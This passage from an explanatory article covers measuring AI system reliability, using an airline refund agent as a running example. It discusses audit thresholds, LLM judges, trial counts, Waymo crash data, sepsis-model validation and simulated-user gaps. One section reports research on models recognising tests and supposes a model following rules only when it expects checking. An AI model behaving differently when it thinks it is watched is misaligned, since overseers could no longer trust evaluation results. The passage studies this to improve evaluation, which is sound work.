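Here π is the probability with which the clerk reviewed that decision, α is the target of 0.20, and η is the step size, say 0.01. An error found in a spot check (π = 0.05) raises the threshold by 0.15, so the clerk reviews more. An error found below the threshold (π = 1) lowers it by 0.002.

The threshold settles when the clerk finds 75 errors below it for every one found in a spot check above it. Each error found in a spot check represents 20 errors above the threshold, 19 of which escape. So 19 of every 95 errors escape, or 20%. If the refund agent is wrong on 5% of requests and clerks correct every error they see, about 1% of requests would still end in a wrong decision.

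The guarantee holds even if passengers adapt to the audits or the confidence scores are poor, though poor scores mean more reviewing. But it is weak when there are few errors. With these settings, the expected share of escaped errors stays within 120/*n* of the target, where *n* is the expected number of errors so far. The refund agent makes about 500 errors a month, so the expected share could differ from the target by up to 24 percentage points after one month and 2 points after a year. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the reviewer is always right, but the airline's clerks sometimes make mistakes.

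### Estimating accuracy without labels

Sometimes nobody can check even a small sample, for example because the data are private. Solozobov describes an open-source tool from a company called NannyML that estimates accuracy from the system's own confidence. If a system is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Suppose that, out of 1,000 decisions, the refund agent is 98% confident in 600, 90% confident in 300 and 70% confident in 100. The estimate is

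(600 × 0.98 + 300 × 0.90 + 100 × 0.70) / 1,000 = 92.8%

Drift is a change after release, and it comes in two kinds. In input drift, the requests change but the right answer to any given request does not. A stormy month may bring more complicated claims, so that the agent is 98% confident in only 300 decisions, 90% confident in 300 and 70% confident in 400. Its estimated accuracy then falls to 84.4%. That estimate is correct if the agent's accuracy at each confidence level still matches that level. It would be too high if, say, many of the new messages were in Portuguese and the agent misread them with full confidence.

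In the second kind of drift, often called concept drift, the right answer to the same request changes. Suppose the airline changes its policy, and 50 of the 1,000 requests should now be decided the other way. The agent decided 49 of those 50 correctly under the old policy, and nobody updates it. It now gets those 49 wrong and the other one right, so its accuracy falls from 92.8% to 88%. The passengers' messages, the agent's decisions and its confidence haven't changed, so the estimate is still 92.8%.

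Any method that uses only the messages, decisions and confidence gives the same estimate before and after the policy change, because those data don't change. True accuracy differs by 4.8 points between the two periods, so the estimate must be off by at least 2.4 points in at least one of them. Fixing this requires other information, such as a clerk's judgement or the text of the new policy.

Solozobov, an independent researcher, tested label-free monitors on 590,540 online purchases, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. He split the purchases into six 30-day periods, trained a simple fraud detector on the first, and ran the monitors on the other five. They tracked changes in the inputs and in the detector's scores and uncertainty. When he added random noise to three of the input fields, the combined monitoring score deviated from normal in all five periods. He then left the inputs alone and relabelled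 a growing share of frauds as legitimate, until only 0.2% of purchases counted as fraud. The monitoring score did not deviate in any period.

The second result follows from the logic above, so it needed no experiment. The first is less reassuring than it looks, because the monitors raised an alarm about a change that did no harm. In the first noisy period, the detector's F1, which combines missed frauds with false alarms, was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without the noise. The study also used a single dataset, artificial drift and a deliberately simple detector.

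Another approach is to train a program to predict accuracy. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) began with a pool of models whose accuracy on many labelled datasets they already knew. For each model-dataset pair, they measured how much the dataset differed from the model's training data. They then trained a small neural network to predict accuracy from that difference. The network adapts to a new model using labelled datasets, then estimates that model's accuracy on unlabelled data.

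The researchers tested the network on two tasks, turning questions into database queries and classifying images. Its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.7 percentage points for queries and 3.8 for images. For five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the network had access only to their text output, and its average error was 4.7 points. Two other methods, based on confidence, were off by 16 to 18 points and consistently overestimated accuracy. A method that looked up the new model's performance on similar labelled datasets was off by about 10 points.

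An average error of 3.7 points is large for a good system. If the refund agent were 95% accurate, a clerk could estimate its accuracy with the same average error by checking about 20 random decisions. At 80% accuracy, she would need to check about 75. The network is more useful to a company that has to compare many new models quickly, since it takes one or two minutes for each. The researchers built their test data so that the right answers stayed fixed. For example, they reworded questions without changing the meaning and altered the lighting of a photograph but not the object in it. The results therefore cover input drift but not changes in what counts as correct.

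### LLM judges

An LLM judge can use some of the outside information that a system's confidence doesn't reflect. It receives the case, the system's output and written criteria, sometimes with a reference answer, and returns a verdict, a score or a preference between two outputs. If the airline gives its judge the new refund policy, the judge can detect that the agent is still applying the old one. It can't detect a change that nobody has written down, such as a new habit among the airline's clerks.

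Judges have known biases. They may favour the answer shown first or the longer one, prefer text that resembles their own, accept a confident but false statement, or change their verdict when someone rewords the criteria. The airline can test for some of these biases by swapping the order of two answers, or by adding empty sentences to a refusal and seeing whether its score rises. A judge built on the same model as the agent may also share its mistakes. Vasquez, whose programs did much worse on independent labels, lists labelling with help from language models as a practice that can make a test circular.

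Agreement between automated judges and experts depends on the task and on how researchers measure it. In *GDPval* (2025), the automated grader agreed with professionals nearly as often as they agreed with one another. In the Amadeus study of τ-bench (2026), people confirmed nearly all the airline cases that GPT-5 had flagged, but nobody checked for errors it had missed.

Missed errors can hide behind a high rate of agreement. Suppose the airline has a judge read the records of 100,000 decisions, about ten months' worth, and it passes 96% of them as correct. Clerks then judge a random 400 of the same decisions without seeing the judge's verdicts:

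| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk passes | 364 | 4 | 368 (92%) |
| Clerk fails | 16 | 16 | 32 (8%) |
| Total | 380 (95%) | 20 (5%) | 400 |

The judge and the clerks agreed on 380 of the 400 decisions, or 95%. But the judge passed 16 of the 32 errors the clerks found, so an airline that relied on the judge to catch errors would miss half of them.

### Correcting the judge with a few human checks

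The airline can still use the judge to estimate the agent's accuracy. It wants to know what share of all 100,000 decisions clerks would pass if they read every one. That share equals the judge's pass rate on all the decisions plus the average difference between the clerks' verdicts and the judge's. The airline already knows the judge's pass rate, and the random sample gives an estimate of the difference:

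estimate = judge's rate on all cases + (clerks' rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

= 96% + (92% − 95%) = 93%

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It removes the judge's average bias even if the judge is inaccurate, as long as the sample is random and the clerks' verdicts are taken as correct.

To find the margin of error, score each of the 400 decisions as the clerk's verdict minus the judge's, where a pass is 1 and a fail is 0. The 16 decisions that only the judge passed score −1, the 4 that only the clerk passed score +1, and the other 380 score 0. The average is −12/400 = −0.03. The variance, which measures how widely the scores spread, is the average of their squares minus the square of their average:

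20/400 − 0.03² = 0.0491

The 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.0491/400), or about 2.2 percentage points. The judge's rate adds almost nothing to this margin because it is calculated from all 100,000 cases. With the clerks' verdicts alone, the variance is 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736 and the margin is 2.7 points. The clerks would then need to check about 600 decisions to reach 2.2 points, so the judge saves about 200 checks, or 33 hours of work.

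This saving depends on how often the judge and the clerks disagree. With 40 disagreements instead of 20, and the same average difference, the margin would be 3.1 points, and the airline would do better to ignore the judge. A refined version of the method avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = clerks' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all cases − judge's rate on the sample)

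A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the clerks' verdicts. The best weight depends on how closely the two sets of verdicts are correlated. For the table above, it is about 0.76, which gives an estimate of 92.8% with a margin of 2.1 points. With 40 disagreements, it drops to about 0.23, and the margin is 2.6 points, slightly smaller than with the clerks' verdicts alone.

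The correction holds only under the conditions in which the airline measured it. If the supplier updates the model behind the judge, the judge may become stricter or more lenient, so the airline has to rerun the judge on all the decisions and on the sample.

The correction also applies only to the average decision, not to each type of request. Requests about bereavement and illness make up 5% of the total, so a sample of 400 contains only about 20 of them. If the judge were too lenient on those requests alone, the airline would barely notice. To detect this, it can send clerks a larger share of these requests and weight each one to account for its chance of selection, as in the audit of refusals.

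## How many trials a reliability claim needs

The airline's clerks checked 400 random decisions and put the refund agent's accuracy at about 93%, give or take two points. That sample is large enough to measure common errors. Some failures, such as paying a passenger's refund to a thief, have to be much rarer, and 400 decisions may not contain one. If the sample contains none, the airline still needs to know how high the failure rate could be.

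### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose the agent fails on a share *p* of requests, and each request is an independent draw from the real mix. The chance that *n* requests contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the airline chooses *n* so that an agent with failure rate *p* would get through without a failure only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

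Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a failure rate of 1%, the answer is 298.1, so the airline needs 299 requests.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Failure-free requests needed | Clerk's time at ten minutes each | Time to receive them at 10,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 | 299 | 50 hours | 1 day |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 500 hours | 9 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 500,000 hours | 25 years |

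Under a shortcut called the rule of three, *n* trials without a failure support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the number of trials needed is about 3/*p*. The 400 decisions would have supported a claimed rate below 0.75% for any kind of failure that the clerks never saw.

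The 95% confidence level limits how often a bad agent passes, but a good agent can also fail the test. An agent that fails on 0.5% of requests, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 requests without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A supplier that wants to pass reliably therefore needs an agent whose failure rate is well below the rate it claims.

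If one of the 299 requests fails, the airline can claim only that the failure rate is below 1.6%. To claim a rate below 1%, it needs 473 requests with one failure, or 628 with two. It also has to choose the number of requests in advance. If it plans 299 requests and extends the test to 473 after seeing one failure, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% gets a second chance to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

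### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Aviation rules require that some aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Applied to hours instead of requests, the formula requires about 3 billion hours without a failure. One copy of the system would need 342,000 years to reach that total, and 10,000 copies running day and night would need 34 years. The requirement is still reasonable, because even at this failure rate the risk across a fleet adds up. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

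Littlewood and Strigini also consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program. After seeing it run for 1,000 hours without failing, the observer should give it a one-half chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. To reach even odds on a billion hours, the observer has to watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

Repairing faults during testing gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and each later repair lowers the failure rate less. In tests of one command and control system, total running time grew almost twelvefold while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), projected the failure records of six experimental programs forward to a requirement of one failure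 per billion ten-hour flights. By this projection, finding just the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of running, depending on the program.

Software may still be this reliable. The telephone switches of the American Bell system reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. But the evidence came from running many copies for years, so nobody could have had it before release.

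### Evidence from outside the test

One reply is that engineers have more evidence than test results, because they know who built the system and how. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has produced an adequate system in all of *n* past projects, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing way to measure similarity for software.

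Johnson and Butler argue in the NASA paper *Design for Validation* that a reliability analysis is feasible only if the system has few interacting parts and they fail in ways that engineers can model simply. Language models fit these conditions poorly because their behaviour comes from billions of parameters that no engineer chose individually.

Cheaper computing has also moved the limit on how much reliability testing can show. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisit their argument after 20 years. They reject the fixed ceilings that others had read into it and say the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Fast simulation now allows enormous numbers of tests, but doubts about whether those tests are scored correctly then matter more than the sample size. The airline has the same problem with its LLM judge, which passed half of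 the errors that clerks found. If the judge misses half of all failures and finds none in 299 decisions, the airline can claim only a failure rate below 2%, not 1%.

A second reply is redundancy, where several versions of a program vote on each answer. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about three times in a trillion runs, and ordinary testing of each version would support that figure. Butler and Finelli object that programmers who work separately still make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. When failures are very rare, measuring how often versions fail together takes as long as testing the whole system.

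Another arrangement pairs a complicated system with a check so simple that it may contain no faults at all. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that high confidence in such a design can come from multiplying two probabilities, the chance that the complicated system fails and the chance that the check has any fault. Suppose the refund agent tries to pay the wrong account once in 1,000 requests. A short program blocks payments to any account except the one that bought the ticket, and the airline's engineers think there is a 1% chance that the program has any fault. The expected rate of wrong payments is then at most one in 100,000. The airline could support the first number with a few thousand requests, but the second is a judgement that the engineers have to defend by inspecting the code.

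The third reply is to release the system gradually and learn from real use. Grazebrook (2016), of Airbus, wrote in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a discussion among safety engineers, that realistic road tests put the public at just as much risk as a well-monitored progressive release. For the refund agent, the airline could begin with 1,000 requests and refunds of up to $100, which limits the loss to $100,000 even if every payment is wrong. After 3,000 requests without an error, it could raise the cap. There is hardly any evidence at the first stage, which is acceptable because the loss is limited. But success with small refunds is weak evidence about large ones if thieves target only the large ones.

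Staged release also means accepting a weaker claim at the start. Littlewood and Strigini would set looser requirements early in a system's life and openly treat this as a social and political decision about risk. A rule for British nuclear plants instead reduced the reliability that anyone needed to claim for the software. Designers could not assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add other protection.

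### What breaks the formula for AI systems

The formula assumes independent trials, tests that match real-world use, one kind of failure and a system that stays the same. None of these assumptions fits AI systems well.

Failures cluster by cause. If the refund agent misreads the rule on downgrades, it will get most downgrade requests wrong, and if it reads the rule correctly it will get most of them right. Twenty test requests about downgrades therefore contain much less information than 20 unrelated ones. Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always agree. For groups of *m* cases:

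effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With 20 related cases and a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives 20/4.8, or about 4 independent cases. A test made of such groups would need about 1,435 requests to match 299 independent ones. The formula was made for averages and is only approximate when there are no failures, but correlation still increases the number of requests needed. The formula also applies to repeated runs. The Princeton team ran 26 airline tasks five times each, and if the correlation between runs of a task were 0.6, those 130 runs would be equivalent to about 38 separate tasks.

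Test cases can also differ from the ones a system meets in use. In the discussion that Grazebrook joined, one engineer calculated that a million miles of driving would show a driverless car's crash rate to be at least as good as a human's. Thomas (2016) added that the car must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. The airline has the same problem if its supplier writes the test messages, because suppliers rarely write the way upset passengers do.

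An average can hide failures in rare, severe cases. In a random sample of 299 requests, only about 15 concern bereavement or illness. If the agent gets all 15 right, the airline can claim only that the agent fails on fewer than 18% of such requests. To claim a rate below 1%, the airline needs 299 such requests without an error, which would take a random sample of almost 6,000. Sampling these requests separately takes far fewer trials.

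The count of trials restarts when the system changes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, so engineers can trust a repaired program only after it has again run for a long time without failing. Replacing a model is a much larger change than repairing one fault. If the airline's supplier replaces the model every three months, each version handles about 30,000 requests. Even if clerks checked all of them and found no errors, the airline could never claim a failure rate below one in 10,000. The airline can rerun old requests on the new model, which helps if the supplier has not trained the model on them.

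### How many miles a self-driving car has to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research institute RAND. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 test cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

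Real cars will crash, so the researchers also calculated how far a car must drive to show that it is 20% better than human drivers. For this, they had to choose a second number, the chance that the test detects a real improvement, and they set it at 80%.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a failure, to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
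| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The report concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and it recommended pilot studies and regulation that changes as evidence arrives. The researchers called even these distances optimistic, because the calculation treated the human rate as known. Police records miss many crashes, and the human death rate had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. But a large improvement is much easier to detect than a small one. By the same formula, a car that halved the injury rate would need about 16 million miles to show it, a tenth of the distance in the table.

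### What Waymo has shown

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers on its website. The latest version covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
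| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Chance cannot explain a gap that wide, since the 95% range for three crashes extends only to about nine. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles to compare them. Its total is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, a figure that assumes a fleet with no deaths.

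The human baseline comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Crash rates vary widely by place, with a human rate for injury crashes of 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so Waymo weights the baseline toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For both its own cars and human drivers, it counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with a count of human crashes would make human drivers look safer than they are.

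Human drivers' crashes go unreported more often than Waymo's. American regulators require Waymo to report any contact that allegedly caused damage or injury, whoever was at fault, while many human drivers never call the police after a crash. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this, using a government estimate that 32% of human injury crashes nationally go unreported. The estimate may be wrong for individual cities, but without the correction Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about three quarters lower than the human rate. Waymo does not correct the figures for airbags and serious injuries, because it has no estimate for airbag crashes, and this probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

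Outside writers accept that dividing crashes by miles is better than just counting them, but they dispute how widely the result applies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* argues that the comparison is only as good as its human benchmark and how closely the places and driving conditions match. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of the kinds of crash that driverless cars have, uses a range of assumptions about which human and driverless crashes would have been reported to the police.

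Waymo names other gaps. Its cities have little snow, and it cannot adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. The human baseline also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested the effect of old cars using insurance claims from 25 million miles of driving. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Nobody has a good baseline for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

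The evidence is weaker on independence because Waymo's staff did much of the research, though journals have reviewed the methods and anyone can download the data. Outsiders still rely on the company for the number of miles driven. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance prices, divided the crashes in the federal reports by mileage that Waymo had disclosed. An error in that mileage would affect every crash rate calculated from it.

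The figures also combine all versions of Waymo's software, so they describe the programme's history rather than the current version. This matters less for Waymo than it would for the refund agent, because Waymo drives so many miles. It had driven 170.7 million by December 2025, so its cars covered about 100 million in the first half of 2026, or almost 4 million a week. If the whole fleet switched to a new version, less than four weeks without a serious crash would be enough to show a rate below the human 0.21 per million miles. Showing a death rate below Kalra and Paddock's national rate would take well over a year without a death, and the software would probably change before then.

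### Why other uses lack this evidence

Several conditions made the driving evidence possible. Miles are an obvious unit of use. An injury or a deployed airbag is a visible failure that doesn't need an expert panel to identify it. The law requires companies to report crashes even when nobody complains. Police forces and transport agencies had recorded human drivers' crashes and mileage for decades, which provided a baseline for the same streets. Cities admitted the cars in stages, so mileage could grow while the exposure was still small.

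| Use | Unit of use | Failures visible without an expert | Human baseline | Reporting of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Miles | Mostly | Police records, same area | Required by law |
| Refund agent | Requests | Rarely | Clerks, if the airline tests them | Up to the airline |
| Chatbot for health questions | Conversations | Seldom, and often much later | None for the same questions | Mostly voluntary |
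| General agent | Unclear, as tasks vary | Depends on the task | None for the full mix | Mostly voluntary |

The evidence for the refund agent could come closest to the evidence for driving. The airline already counts requests, its random audits can supply the failure rate, and a second group of clerks can supply the human baseline. The agent lacks Waymo's volume, so the airline can support a claim of one failure in 1,000 but not one in a million.

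A company that runs a health chatbot has plenty of conversations but no record of what happened afterwards. A person who follows bad advice may see a doctor weeks later, and the doctor may never hear about the chatbot, so the company would learn of few harms even if the advice were poor. To support a reliability claim, the company would have to follow a random sample of users and compare them with similar people who asked a nurse.

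Developers of general agents have the least evidence for a reliability claim, because a thousand error-free tasks of one type don't count towards the others. They can still apply the rule of three to one narrow action at a time. If an agent has deleted files on 3,000 independent occasions without removing anything the user wanted to keep, the developer can claim an error rate below one in 1,000 for that action, in those conditions and for that version of the agent.

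## Whether test results carry over to real use

External validity is the degree to which a test result holds for the people, tasks and settings of actual use. Even a test with thousands of cases and a perfect answer key can lack it. Most companies put an AI system into use based on tests they ran outside the setting where it will be used, often in controlled settings that, as Rao and colleagues note, can't reproduce the variety of real use. Waymo, by contrast, measures its cars on the streets where people ride in them.

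Suppose the airline's supplier measured the refund agent at 95% on its own test requests. The airline could see a different figure because its requests are harder, or because its booking database works differently from the supplier's copy. Its passengers may not write like the people or programs that played passengers in the test. The airline may have requirements for a completed refund that the test didn't check. The model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Even if the result holds on the first day, drift can later make it inaccurate.

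### Different cases

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health records, released a program that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and 7% of the stays involved sepsis. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the program's AUC, a measure of how well it distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without, was 0.63. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents.

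The patients were only part of the reason, because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and the researchers used a different definition. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone were an imprecise way to identify sepsis. The program also used antibiotics to help predict sepsis, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection.

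Later studies give better evidence that the program's performance depends on the patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the program did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated version at four American health systems, using the same clinical definition of sepsis at each. Its AUC ranged from 0.65, which is poor, to 0.84, which is good.

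Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own past patients. In the 2026 study, which covered 227,091 hospital visits, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and was higher than the first version's at every site. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the study supported the developer's figures. Live alerts may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that define a sepsis case, which would inflate the program's measured accuracy, but the recorded rate of sepsis did not change significantly. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

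Even with a good AUC, how often an alarm is correct depends on how common the illness is. At the University of Michigan, a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases also flagged 17% of patients without sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 4.1% of visits there, so only 13 of every 100 flagged patients had it. At a hospital where sepsis occurred in 1.8% of visits, the same error rates would mean that only 6 of every 100 flagged patients had it. Similarly, if fraud were rarer among an airline's passengers than in the supplier's test, a larger share of its agent's fraud flags would be false.

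### Different surroundings

A system also depends on the equipment, data and staff routines around it. The second sepsis program can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Epic advises hospitals to discard those early scores. In 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and 30.1% at Michigan, the patient met the criteria for sepsis within that hour, before any blood count came back. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and analyse blood.

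The published AUC excludes unscored patients. A threshold that catches 60% of scored sepsis cases catches about 54% of all sepsis cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan. Some of the difference between the two sites may reflect how ill patients are when they arrive rather than how fast the laboratory is.

The alarm threshold didn't transfer between hospitals either. To catch 60% of the scored cases, Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. Each hospital had retrained the program on its own patients, so the same score could mean different things in different places. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases.

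The refund agent could run into a similar problem. Suppose the supplier tested it on a complete copy of a booking database, but the airline's live database records cancellations only overnight. Even with a better model, the agent would refuse valid claims for several hours after each cancellation, because the database would still list the flight as running.

### Different users

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave that role to 451 people recruited online, who worked through the benchmark's 165 airline and retail tasks with an agent built on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, and its best result was 77.8%. It therefore failed about 1.6 times as often with people as with the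 easiest simulated customer.

The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers often gave a name, email address and order number at the start, while people were more likely to ask for help with a return and leave the agent to find out the rest.

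The participants were still acting, and someone with an invented booking has less reason to be upset than a stranded passenger, so the gap in real use could be larger. Zhou's team also instructed a model to behave more like a person. Some features of its messages became more human, but overall it resembled people less than before.

Some groups of users also get worse service than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete 18 of the retail tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage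 points, though one of the two groups had only 22 people in that age range. Differences between countries were too small to rule out chance.

The choice of simulated customer also affects the score. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A supplier could raise its published score by choosing a more helpful simulated customer.

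Tests with simulated customers can underestimate an agent. On tasks the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. Part of this difference is a selection effect, because tasks picked for five failures in a row tend to go better on another try.

### A different definition of done

SWE-bench Verified judges code only by tests. In open-source projects, maintainers also read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the software. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of the changes had passed the tests, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

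The maintainers also reviewed changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before, and this time they accepted only 68% of them. METR used that figure as a baseline, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. The models' acceptance scores were on average 24 points lower than their test scores with this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge. Some did not fix the problem or broke other parts of the software, while others worked but ignored the project's standards for code.

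METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't meet the maintainers' standard. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after feedback, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for later models. The reviewers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks.

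Tests can also reject good work, as OpenAI found in its audits. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. When it checked this on 27 tasks, it found only one where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

Customers and automatic scorers disagree in a similar way. Zhou's participants judged that 70.6% of the conversations τ-bench scored as failures were successful, and that 33% of those it scored as successes failed or only partly succeeded. Like user ratings, these judgements don't settle whether a conversation succeeded. But if a third of passengers think their request is unfinished when the agent closes it, many of them will contact the airline again.

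### A system that behaves differently under test

A test score is useful only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Some models show signs of recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records of chats and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which kind each one was. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

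These figures come from asking the models directly, and Li's team treats them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. The test and real records also differed in ways that made them easier to tell apart. Chats made up 76% of the test records but only 56% of the real ones, so a judge that called every chat a test and every agent session real would score 0.60. The real records came from public sources and probably don't match any company's actual traffic.

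Recognising a test doesn't by itself change a model's answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that all six open models it examined internally distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of this awareness was measured.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, the effect on its score depends on what the score measures. A model calculating a partial refund for an airline usually has little reason to calculate differently in a test. A score for following rules is more likely to be misleading, because a model might follow a rule only when it expects someone to check. The score could also be too low, since a model may break a rule in a simulation because nothing real is at stake. The airline cannot use the rate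 at which a model recognises tests to work out how much to adjust its score.

The airline can measure the same behaviour in tests and in real use. If the agent skipped the identity check in 0.5% of test conversations but 3% of real ones, the test figure would be a poor forecast. The agent might have recognised when it was being tested, or real passengers might have been more insistent than those in the tests.

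### Where results carried over

Some field studies have found clear benefits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda, a Kenyan company, where some clinicians had an assistant built on a language model. Physicians who rated the visits found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without the assistant. The effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use it. When language models rated the same visits, the benefit was larger, with 22% fewer treatment errors, so the estimated benefit depended partly on who or what rated the visits.

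*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial in which 68 medical students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The cases already contained the relevant facts, and the students knew enough medicine to judge the model's suggestions.

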